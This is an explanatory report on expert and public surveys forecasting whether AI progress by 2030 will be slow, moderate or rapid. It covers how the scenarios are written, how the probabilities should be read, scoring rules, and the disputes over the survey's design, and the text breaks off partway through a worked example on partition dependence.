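# The Probability of Rapid AI Progress by 2030: How Scenario Forecasts Are Made, Read and Used

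## The three scenarios for 2030 and the terms needed to read a forecast

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and studies their accuracy, reported that the average expert on its artificial intelligence (AI) panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by the end of 2030. Progress counts as rapid if the world at that date looks more like the institute's rapid scenario, in which AI systems can surpass the best human workers, than like either of two slower ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the figure with the public predictions of the leaders of the big AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The figure is low compared with those predictions, but rather high for a change of that size within about five years.

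The 23% figure for the rapid scenario is easy to misread. The scenario is several paragraphs long and combines many separate achievements, and respondents had rules about which achievements count. The survey also asked respondents what share of a future panel would pick each scenario, so critics have disputed whether the answers are probabilities at all. Readers need the scenario's text, the rules and a few forecasting terms to use the number.

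### What the scenarios describe

In this field, a scenario is a written description of a possible state of the world at a set date. The institute wrote three for the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and a competitor that can beat the best people in the rapid one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios and summarized the rapid one as AI systems surpassing humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. All three scenarios cover the same domains, so readers can compare them row by row.

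| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, make fast advances in solar-cell chemistry | Autonomous researchers compress years of work into days, weeks or months |
| Software | AI handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelance engineer outperforms AI |
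| Creative work | AI writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting | AI drafts a long novel that a mainstream publisher could release after ordinary editing | AI writes a novel of Pulitzer Prize calibre |
| Assistance | AI plans and books a week's family holiday from a few prompts | AI also rearranges the bookings when weather or delays intervene | AI negotiates the novel's book and film contracts and runs the marketing |
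| Robotics | Robots load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional guidance | Robots do it in any US home, as fast as most people and without guidance | Robots do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing if it fails meanwhile |

The full texts cover much more, including driving and customer service. In the slow scenario, no car has reached "level 5", the industry's term for a vehicle that can drive itself wherever and whenever a typical person could. Level-5 taxis exist in the moderate scenario. In the rapid scenario, they are on average 99.9% safer than cars with human drivers and can also drive off-road. In customer service, AI resolves most complaints in the slow scenario, could replace nearly all of a company's staff in the moderate one, and does the job so well in the rapid one that no human agent can outperform it. Human leadership still has value in the rapid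 scenario, mostly for setting a general direction.

In the moderate scenario, AI completes more software jobs than in the slow one, and the jobs are longer. The rapid scenario uses a different measure, comparing AI with the best human engineer rather than looking at job length. "Slow" is relative, because even the slow scenario includes progress since 2025, with kitchen robots in some homes and AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

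### What counts, and what happens when progress is uneven

Respondents had to apply two rules. The first was to judge each scenario by what AI can do, regardless of how widely it is adopted. The world could match a scenario even if regulation, social norms or slow integration into firms kept AI from doing work it was capable of. For example, if by 2030 a company has built a taxi that can drive anywhere a person can, it counts even if every city bans it. A forecaster can therefore give rapid progress a high probability and still expect modest changes in jobs or economic growth.

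Under the second rule, a capability counts only if some AI system can do the task inexpensively and reliably. The computing must cost no more than a suitable human professional would have earned in 2025 for spending the same amount of time on the task. If a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and the system works on the accounts for two hours, its computing may cost up to $60. Reliability depends on the context, but usually means doing at least as well as the people who did the job professionally in 2025. A system does not meet this standard if it produces only one prize-worthy novel in a thousand attempts, or if its computing costs a hundred times an engineer's pay to finish a program.

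Taken literally, the cost rule gives a fast system a small budget, because ten minutes of its work must cost no more than ten minutes of a person's pay, even if the person would need a week to do the same task. Karger and colleagues summarise the rule more loosely, as doing the task as inexpensively as humans do it today. The two readings will probably give the same result for most of the capabilities in the table, but may not for expensive systems that work very quickly.

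Neither rule covers uneven progress. The researchers acknowledged that respondents might expect slow progress in some capabilities and fast progress in others, and told them to choose the scenario that fits best overall. A scenario therefore counts as realised if it is the closest of the three, even when parts of it did not happen. If AI in 2030 outperforms every freelance engineer and runs research projects alone, but household robots still need help with the cups, one judge might call that rapid and another moderate, depending on how much weight each gives to robots. The instructions set no weights. Under the same rule, a world that falls short of the slow scenario still counts as slow, because there is no lower scenario.

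The rapid scenario would be the best match if everything in its description came true, but it can also be the best match when much of the description turns out to be wrong. The probability that the whole description comes true is therefore lower than the probability that rapid is the best match, perhaps much lower.

### The two surveys

The 23% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of roughly monthly surveys, or "waves", that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. The scenario question was part of the first wave. By the time Murphy and colleagues published, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who are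 people with a record of exceptional accuracy. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Later waves cover other subjects. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* deals with catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* deals with longer lives and greater wealth.

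Karger and colleagues, a team from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, ran the second survey from October 2025 to February 2026. We call it the economic effects survey. The final sample held 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average, while the median expert in a LEAP wave took 44 minutes. The researchers asked them how likely each scenario was, and then what growth, employment and the distribution of wealth would look like if it came about.

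In both surveys, a panel of experts will decide at the end of 2030 which scenario came true, because no statistical office will publish this. The scenario question is therefore "panel-resolved".

### Probabilities, medians and percentiles

When a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the number is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly that person expects rapid progress. It can't be a frequency counted over repeated cases, because the year 2030 will happen only once. One way to interpret the 20% is as a bet, where the forecaster should consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if rapid progress happens and nothing otherwise. Because the three scenarios are alternatives, a forecaster's probabilities for them must add up to 100%, such as 30% for slow, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid.

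A panel's headline figure combines many such answers, and it depends on the method used. Five people who answer 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% have a median (the middle value) of 10% and an average of 20%. The 23% is an average. Murphy and colleagues chose averages for the scenario question because average probabilities still add up to 100% across the scenarios, while medians may not. But a few very high answers can pull an average up, so 23% is not necessarily the typical expert's answer.

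Many other questions concern a quantity, and forecasters answer them with percentiles. One LEAP question was about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. A person who answers 9% for the 25th percentile, 18% for the 50th and 28% for the 75th thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, a one-in-two chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. The 50th percentile is that person's median forecast.

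Those three numbers are the expert panel's median answers at each percentile. Each expert gave a median forecast, and 18% is the median of those forecasts. The range from 9% to 28% gives a rough idea of how unsure individual experts were. A different range, from 9% to 30%, contains the middle half of the experts' median forecasts and measures how much they disagreed with one another. The two ranges are almost the same here, but they need not be, because experts can be very unsure individually and still give similar medians, or be very sure and disagree widely.

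### Tails and conditions

The tail of a distribution is its far end, such as the highest tenth of outcomes. A forecaster whose 90th percentile for annual economic growth is 5% sees a one-in-ten chance of higher growth, but hasn't said whether that means 6% or 30%. What a survey shows about the tails depends on which percentiles it collects. LEAP typically goes no further than the 25th and 75th, which leaves out how forecasters spread the quarter of probability at each end. Murphy and colleagues estimate this by fitting a smooth curve through each person's answers, and warn that the results may be less reliable there. The economic effects survey went out to the 10th and 90th percentiles for selected questions.

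An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the chance that a given scenario never arrives. A conditional forecast assumes that it has. Suppose someone gives rapid progress 20%, and expects growth to average 4% a year if it happens and 2% otherwise. That person's unconditional expectation is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.4%. A dramatic conditional forecast can thus sit behind an unremarkable headline. (The sum works for averages. Medians do not combine this way.)

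Confusing the two kinds leads to misreadings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth LEAP wave, which ran in April and May 2026. Panellists forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined for this question as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

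A forecaster who held exactly these views would put the unconditional chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The chance would reach 50% somewhere between those dates, years later than the 2050 date the headline suggests.

A second mistake is to read conditional forecasts as claims about cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a known flaw of the method. In its example, people ask what will happen if a party wins an election when they want to know what the victory would cause. The forecaster in the growth example expects two points more growth with rapid AI progress than without it, but part of that gap may reflect a belief that a booming economy would pay for more AI research. The gap would then overstate how much growth AI itself adds.

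### Why a scoring rule can reward honesty

Researchers will eventually be able to grade some of these forecasts against what happened. LEAP grades probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

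The reason for squaring shows up when a forecaster considers shading the truth. Take someone who believes the probability is 20%. Before the outcome is known, that person can work out the score to expect from each possible report:

- An honest 20% gives 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.
- A report of 10% gives 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17, and so does a report of 30%.
- A report of 50% gives 0.25.
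- A report of 0% gives 0.20.

Forecasters always get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and a scoring rule with this property is called "proper". If the true belief is *b* and the report is *r*, the expected score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't control the first term. The second is zero when the report equals the belief and grows as the two move apart.

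Simpler rules can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting zero. Everyone who thought an event less likely than not would do best to report zero, so the answers to a survey that paid by this rule would not distinguish a 5% belief from a 40% one. For percentiles, LEAP uses a different proper rule. At the 25th percentile, it penalises a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low, and at the 75th it does the reverse.

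A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only to the extent that payment rises in step with the score. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to make more extreme forecasts. A forecaster who needs to finish first, rather than do well on average, may gain by reporting 2% or 60% when they believe the probability is 20%, because a forecast close to everyone else's rarely wins a contest.

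## What forecasters have estimated, and the reasons they give

Between June 2025 and March 2026, researchers asked large panels three times how likely the three scenarios were. The average probability given to rapid progress ranged from 12.6% among superforecasters in the economic effects survey to 26% among the public in the first LEAP wave. No group considered rapid progress the most likely scenario.

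The 2025 figures in the table below come from Murphy and colleagues, and the others come from Karger and colleagues, who compared their own results with a LEAP wave that ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026. They gave only medians for that wave. "AI experts" are people who work on AI in industry or policy.

| Survey and dates | Group (respondents) | Rapid: average (mean) | Rapid: median | Rapid: middle half of answers |
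|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 1, summer 2025 | Experts | 23% | 20% | 10–30% |
| LEAP Wave 1, summer 2025 | Public | 26% | 23% | 12–35% |
| Economic effects survey, October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists (69) | 14.0% | 10% | 7–20% |
| Economic effects survey | AI experts (52) | 16.1% | 15% | 5–20% |
| Economic effects survey | Superforecasters (38) | 12.6% | 10% | 5–15% |
| Economic effects survey | Public (401) | 18.1% | 19% | 5–25% |
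| LEAP, February to March 2026 | All experts (231) | – | 20% | 10–30% |
| LEAP, February to March 2026 | Economists (54) | – | 20% | 10–30% |
| LEAP, February to March 2026 | AI experts (126) | – | 23% | 12–30% |
| LEAP, February to March 2026 | Computer scientists (51) | – | 15% | 10–25% |
| LEAP, February to March 2026 | Superforecasters (55) | – | 15% | 10–28% |
| LEAP, February to March 2026 | Public (706) | – | 20% | 15–29% |

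The experts' median estimate was 20% in both 2025 and 2026, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 30% both times. The well-known 23% from 2025 is an average, so comparing it with the 2026 median gives the false impression that experts' expectations fell slightly.

The two projects' estimates differ more for slow progress than for rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave the slow scenario 28% on average in 2025. In the economic effects survey, the average was 38.6% for economists, 38.1% for AI experts and 45.0% for superforecasters, who thought slow progress slightly more likely than moderate. The panels and dates differed, so the gap does not show that anyone changed their mind. Individuals also disagreed most about the slow scenario. A quarter of the AI experts in the economic effects survey gave it 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Economists still gave moderate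 or rapid progress a combined 61.4% chance on average.

Forecasts differ less between professions than the professions' reputations suggest. In the 2026 LEAP wave, computer scientists' median probability of rapid progress was 15%, lower than the economists'. The AI experts were the only group whose median for rapid progress (23%) was above its median for slow progress (20%). The sample included 51 computer scientists, so a gap of a few points may mean little. Murphy and colleagues compared the professions in pairs on all the questions about the pace of AI in the first three waves. Only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

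On most of those questions, members of the public expected less progress than experts did, yet in 2025 they gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than experts did. One possible reason is that people with no firm view may divide 100% roughly evenly among the three options, giving each about 33%. That would raise the figure for an unlikely option even if they didn't really expect rapid progress.

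### How views moved between 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey wave in its eighth, in April and May 2026. Respondents placed AI's impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

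In 2025, experts saw a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8, and the public saw a 43% chance. By the spring of 2026 the experts' probabilities were 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which add up to 70%. Some panellists answered only once, so the best evidence of a change comes from those who answered both times. Each person's probabilities give an expected level, and the averages of these moved as follows:

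| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability from one level to the next level up raises a forecaster's expected level by 0.2. By that measure, the typical expert's shift was modest and the superforecasters' was about twice as large. About 74% of people ended within one level of where they had started, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The clearest change was among superforecasters, who most often gave the highest probability to "technology of the decade" in 2025 and to "technology of the century" in 2026.

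These results do not imply that the same people now give rapid progress by 2030 a higher probability. The Richter question runs to 2040 and concerns effects on society, which depend on adoption as well as capability. Experts' median for the rapid scenario was still 20% in early March 2026. They may have become more confident about the 2030s without changing their view of 2030, or they may have changed their minds after March.

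In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a rapid scenario will arrive, but its summary does not report the answers. In the tenth wave, which ended on 7 July 2026, the institute used the scenarios as assumptions for forecasts about health, growth and happiness. Its summary of that wave gives no new probabilities for the scenarios.

### What company leaders predicted

Murphy and colleagues reported that company leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. They based this summary on public statements by the heads of four AI companies between December 2024 and August 2025. The statements vary a good deal, and none of the leaders was answering the same question as the panel.

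Elon Musk, who leads xAI and Tesla, made the boldest forecast. In December 2024 he put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Of the statements about AI's capabilities, only this one includes a number, but there is no agreed test for "combined intelligence". In August 2025 he endorsed a user's claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. That is a forecast of adoption, which the scenarios leave out.

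Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. This forecast comes closest to the rapid scenario. It is less demanding in some ways, because the scenario has AI outperforming every freelance software engineer rather than almost all of them, and Amodei set no conditions on cost or reliability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2027, but its forecast did not cover household robots. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That is also partly a forecast of adoption.

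Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. "Probably" suggests a chance above 50%, but Altman did not define AGI in that remark.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind does not fit this summary well. In August 2025 he said he expected something that could reasonably count as AGI in perhaps five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035, possibly at the lower end of that range. Most of the range falls after the scenarios' deadline, so someone who held this view could easily put the probability of rapid progress by 2030 below 50%. The gap between experts and company leaders is very large for Musk and Amodei but may be small for Hassabis.

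Some panellists explained their low forecasts by pointing to the leaders' past predictions. One called Amodei's prediction that AI would do 90% of US coding within six months a dud, and another recalled Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust the leaders' next date, but they are weaker evidence against rapid progress by 2030, because a forecast for 2027 can be three years late and still come true by then.

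### Whether recent progress will continue

Respondents wrote 1.7 million words to explain their forecasts in the first three LEAP waves, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. The published excerpts show the arguments respondents made, but are less reliable for judging how many people held each one. Several excerpts explain forecasts on narrower questions, such as how AI would score on a mathematics test.

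Two experts looked at nearly the same period and drew opposite conclusions. One did not think the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 justified expecting rapid progress in the next five. The other called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought another five could bring highly autonomous systems.

The disagreement was more precise on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best score at the time of the survey was 19%. Experts with high forecasts observed that scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months. One of them expected the gains to speed up as scores approached 50%, because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Others pointed out that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering,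 were new and probably had easy improvements left. Companies also have a reason to keep investing in mathematics, because it is useful in many kinds of research.

Experts with low forecasts used an S-curve too, but placed AI much further along it. They thought the fastest progress was over, and many doubted that letting a model compute for longer would overcome basic limits in its design. One respondent also described, without fully accepting it, the worry that developers would run out of good training data.

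A benchmark score has to level off because it cannot exceed 100%, whereas a technology levels off when its methods stop yielding improvements. Progress can therefore continue while a score flattens, and a steeply rising score does not show that the methods can improve much further.

In the eighth LEAP wave, the typical expert seems to expect AI progress to slow after 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the wave opened in April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that the length first doubles in about seven months, and that the next doubling takes more than two years.

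If the length instead kept doubling every seven months, it would reach roughly nine weeks of full-time work by the end of 2030, compared with up to five days for the software jobs in the moderate scenario. The simplest argument for a high probability is therefore that AI could pass the moderate scenario in software without a breakthrough if the trend continued. The comparison is rough because test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs and 80% success is well short of "almost all". The medians also come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. Superforecasters expected less of a slowdown, with a median date of 2028 for eight-hour tasks, although superforecasters had given rapid progress some of the lowest probabilities a few months earlier.

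Experts have previously expected slowdowns that did not happen. In the survey's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, would be 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score represents only five solved problems out of 15, and earlier models had already solved three between them, but GPT-5.2 still reached the forecast score about five years early.

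### Whether AI can speed up its own development

A forecaster can expect rapid progress even if current trends fall short of it, provided that AI takes over much of AI research. Better systems would help build still better ones, and each round could take less time than the last. METR (2025) describes the possible result as progress at the current rate compressed into months, and notes that AI developers already watch for the ability to cause such a speedup. The argument matters especially for the rapid scenario because that scenario covers many fields. AI is strongest in software, and if automated researchers arrived by 2028, for example, they would have two years to work on the fields that lag behind.

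The best reply concerns bottlenecks. One LEAP expert compared the economy to world shipping: if ships carried far more cargo, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now. The economy may have thousands of such bottlenecks, and people will discover many of them only when everything around them speeds up.

The expert was writing about AI's effect on the economy, but the same reasoning applies to a research laboratory. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole process takes 28% of its former time, so research runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, research would run only five times faster. The remaining 20% might be long training runs or experiments that need scarce computers.

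This reply is a strong argument against an explosion of capabilities within weeks, but a weaker one against the rapid scenario, which allows several years. Research that runs 3.6 times faster for two years produces about seven years' worth of progress at the old pace. The probability of rapid progress then depends mostly on when the speed-up begins and how much of the work stays slow. METR says that experts disagree about whether automated AI research would transform the economy, and that researchers have trouble interpreting even the measurements they have.

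### Hidden difficulties and the physical world

Another group of sceptics thinks that outsiders underestimate what jobs involve. One expert, adapting an old saying, wrote that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. The same expert wrote that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and that even unexpectedly fast advances in AI would meet barriers nobody had foreseen.

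Part of this is about adoption, which respondents were told to ignore. Many of the reasons economists gave Karger and colleagues for expecting modest growth, such as slow uptake by firms and an ageing population, also have no bearing on what AI will be able to do. Some respondents may still have let these reasons influence their scenario probabilities.

The part about capability is harder to dismiss, because the scenarios count only what AI does reliably. Long jobs have many steps, and small error rates add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects them. A person doing the same job notices mistakes and goes back to fix them. Whether AI can do that over weeks of work is probably a better test of the rapid scenario than its score on any single problem. Optimists can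 answer that AI has been completing longer tasks at the same success rate, which would not happen if errors simply accumulated.

Physical work raises a separate doubt, because evidence about software is little help in forecasting the robots in the rapid scenario. Among the early LEAP questions, the closest test is the one on driverless taxis, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert forecast that this share would reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster forecast 8%, one of the larger disagreements between the two groups. Experts with high forecasts often argued that cars driving themselves within limited areas had already proved that they work. Those with low forecasts could point to years of missed promises. All these forecasts depend partly on regulation and business decisions, so a low share of trips would not prove that the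 cars can't drive.

Under the best-match rule, slow progress in robotics lowers the chance of a rapid outcome without ruling it out. Some people may have given low probabilities because they were judging whether every part of the description would come true. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", which makes more sense as a reaction to the full description than as a judgment about which of three descriptions is closest.

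### Money, energy and cost

Most arguments for continued progress assume that companies will keep spending more on computers, and the median LEAP expert expected them to. The median forecast was that private investment in AI, on one widely used measure, would rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. The median forecast for the total capacity of the world's largest class of data centre was 92 gigawatts in 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Experts also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from a baseline of about 1%. Energy could still limit progress if demand grows faster than these forecasts, but the typical expert expected supply to grow.

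Forecasters who agreed on such numbers could still interpret them differently. In the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some saw the building boom and the high valuations of AI companies as signs of a bubble. On that view, spending has exceeded what AI can earn. If investors cut their funding, the next generations of models would have less computing power than the trend requires, and progress could slow well before 2030 even if the methods still worked. Others expected AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to raise companies' revenues dramatically without a larger workforce. That revenue would then pay for the computers needed to produce the next agents.

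The scenarios' cost rule also weakens one argument for high estimates. Several experts noted that a model scores better when it can use more computing on each problem, and one thought that models available in mid-2025 might already exceed 30% on FrontierMath if given a very large amount. Such a gain is progress on a benchmark with no spending limit, but under the cost rule an expensive success in 2028 would count toward the rapid scenario only if its price fell far enough by the end of 2030.

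## Writing the scenarios

The estimates in the previous section are answers about three written scenarios, so they depend partly on how those scenarios were written. The writers had to decide how many scenarios to offer, how much progress the slowest and fastest should describe, and how many capabilities to include in each. They also had to decide whether a scenario would count only if all its capabilities arrived, or if it matched reality better than the others did. Different choices could have produced quite different percentages from the same respondents with the same beliefs.

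### Bundling capabilities

Karger and colleagues list five domains that the scenarios cover: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (acting independently on long tasks) and robotics. A forecaster might give each domain a 50% chance of reaching the rapid scenario's level by the end of 2030 and assume that success in some domains doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance that all five reach that level would then be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

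The chance that rapid is the best match is much higher, but it depends on how the judges measure closeness. Suppose they count successes. The slow scenario has none of the five, the rapid scenario has all five, and the moderate one is halfway between, at two and a half. A world with four or five successes is therefore closest to rapid. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, five have exactly four successes and one has all five, so rapid is the best match in 6 cases out of 32, or 19%. If the survey had offered only the slow and rapid scenarios, three successes would have been enough, and the same beliefs about AI would have given a figure of 50%.

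Treating the five domains as independent is unrealistic, because progress in all of them depends on much the same computers, methods and investment. As an example of a shared cause, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI greatly speeds up AI research. If it does, each capability has an 80% chance of arriving, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each capability still has a 50% chance overall.

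| How the five capabilities are linked | All five arrive | Rapid matches best | Moderate matches best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 19% | 63% |
| One shared cause | 16% | 37% | 26% |
| They arrive together or not at all | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Correlation between capabilities makes the middle scenario less likely and the scenarios at both ends more likely. Two experts can therefore agree on the odds of every capability and still disagree widely about rapid progress. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and treats the capabilities as independent would have to give each one about a 50% chance. If the expert gives each capability only a 20% chance, the 20% for rapid progress makes sense only if the capabilities arrive more or less together. If they were independent, the chance of rapid progress would be below 1%.

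Robots make the choice between "all must occur" and "best match" especially important. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the four non-physical capabilities all arrive and a 50% chance that none do, while robots have an independent 10% chance. The rapid scenario then has a 5% chance under "all must occur" but a 50% chance under "best match", because four of the five capabilities are enough to make it the closest fit. The forecast therefore depends mostly on robots under the first rule, while they hardly affect it under the second.

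The strict rule's one advantage is that judges could check a list item by item. But most possible worlds would satisfy none of the three descriptions, so the survey would need a large "none of these" option. The best-match rule avoids this problem, though LEAP's instructions set no weights, so the equal weights used here are an assumption.

### Why added detail can persuade

Adding an achievement to a description cannot make it more likely, since every world with all six achievements also has the first five. People often judge the longer description more likely anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely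 suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break plus the invasion.

The invasion made the break easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Another of their experiments suggests how much such links matter. They asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%.

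The rapid scenario falls somewhere between these two cases. Writing a prize-winning novel doesn't cause a robot to fix the plumbing, but a reader can explain both by imagining one very capable kind of AI. The experiments don't apply exactly, because under the best-match rule a longer description isn't automatically less likely. But they do give a reason to worry that a story's coherence alone raises estimates. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that relying mainly on them to assess probabilities can be highly misleading.

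### Whether the slow scenario is slow enough

The sharpest public criticism of LEAP's scenarios concerned the lowest one, the slow scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) posted *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, within days of the report's release. Bouchard argued that the slow scenario already describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents could not choose stagnation or answer "none". Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which progress more or less stops until 2031, or continues only in modest steps.

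In a later addition, Bouchard compared the scenario with a forecast from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. Bouchard considers the site optimistic about AI, yet its forecast put household robots that can do various chores in mid-2032, more than a year after the slow scenario's deadline. This suggests that the slow scenario may be too fast, but Bouchard noted that the comparison depends on how one reads the scenario. It can be read as requiring only a slow robot that needs occasional help in some homes, which is a fairly low bar.

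Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in the discussion below the post. Murphy's main point was that "best matching" includes worlds where progress is slower than in the slow scenario or faster than in the rapid one. More scenarios would have covered the range better, but they would have given respondents more to read, and tired respondents give worse answers. Murphy would not use this question to learn about extreme outcomes, and pointed to other LEAP questions that cover a wider range. Some panellists had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already been achieved. Murphy conceded that the published results should have made clear that each percentage referred to the best match.

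So one reader took the same few paragraphs to describe near-AGI, while others thought they described the present. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as a plateau close to current capabilities. Another participant in the discussion thought the question mixed up two disagreements, one about what AI could already do and one about how far it would go. They suggested defining the lowest scenario as no significant improvement on 2025 and asking about current capabilities separately. Murphy replied that the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that the extra length had its own drawback.

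Murphy is right that the survey covers stagnation, but it does so within the slow scenario. The experts' average of 28% for slow progress in 2025 therefore combines the chance of a complete stall with the chance of any progress short of moderate, and readers can't tell from it how likely a stall is.

The choice of lowest scenario should not affect the probability of rapid progress. Whether the world of 2030 is closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one depends only on those two texts, so a perfectly consistent forecaster would give rapid progress the same probability if the institute added a stagnation scenario at the bottom. Bouchard worried that real forecasters are not this consistent, because the options offered act as an anchor and pull estimates towards them. Murphy thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand the best-match rule. Bouchard replied that sophistication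 doesn't remove the anchor, and that nobody can measure its effect from a single version of the question.

### How the list of options changes the answer

Psychologists have studied this problem in other fields, and their results mostly support Bouchard's worry. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever categories the question offers. They called this "partition dependence" because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they believe.

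Fox and Clemen ran five studies. The first two showed the bias, both for distinct events and for quantities on a continuous scale. The third and fourth showed that it weakens as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, the field that studies how to draw out probabilities like these, showed the bias too. Knowing a lot about AI should therefore help LEAP's respondents, but skill with probabilities may not be enough to prevent the bias.

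A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, looks for ways to reduce the bias and models a judgment as a mixture of the person's real evidence and an equal-shares starting point. A made-up example shows what such a mixture would do to the scenario question. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 10% chance of rapid progress, and the answer gives 70% of the weight to that evidence and 30% to equal shares:

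- With two options, rapid and not rapid, the answer is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 22%.
- With the three LEAP options, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 33.3, or 17%.
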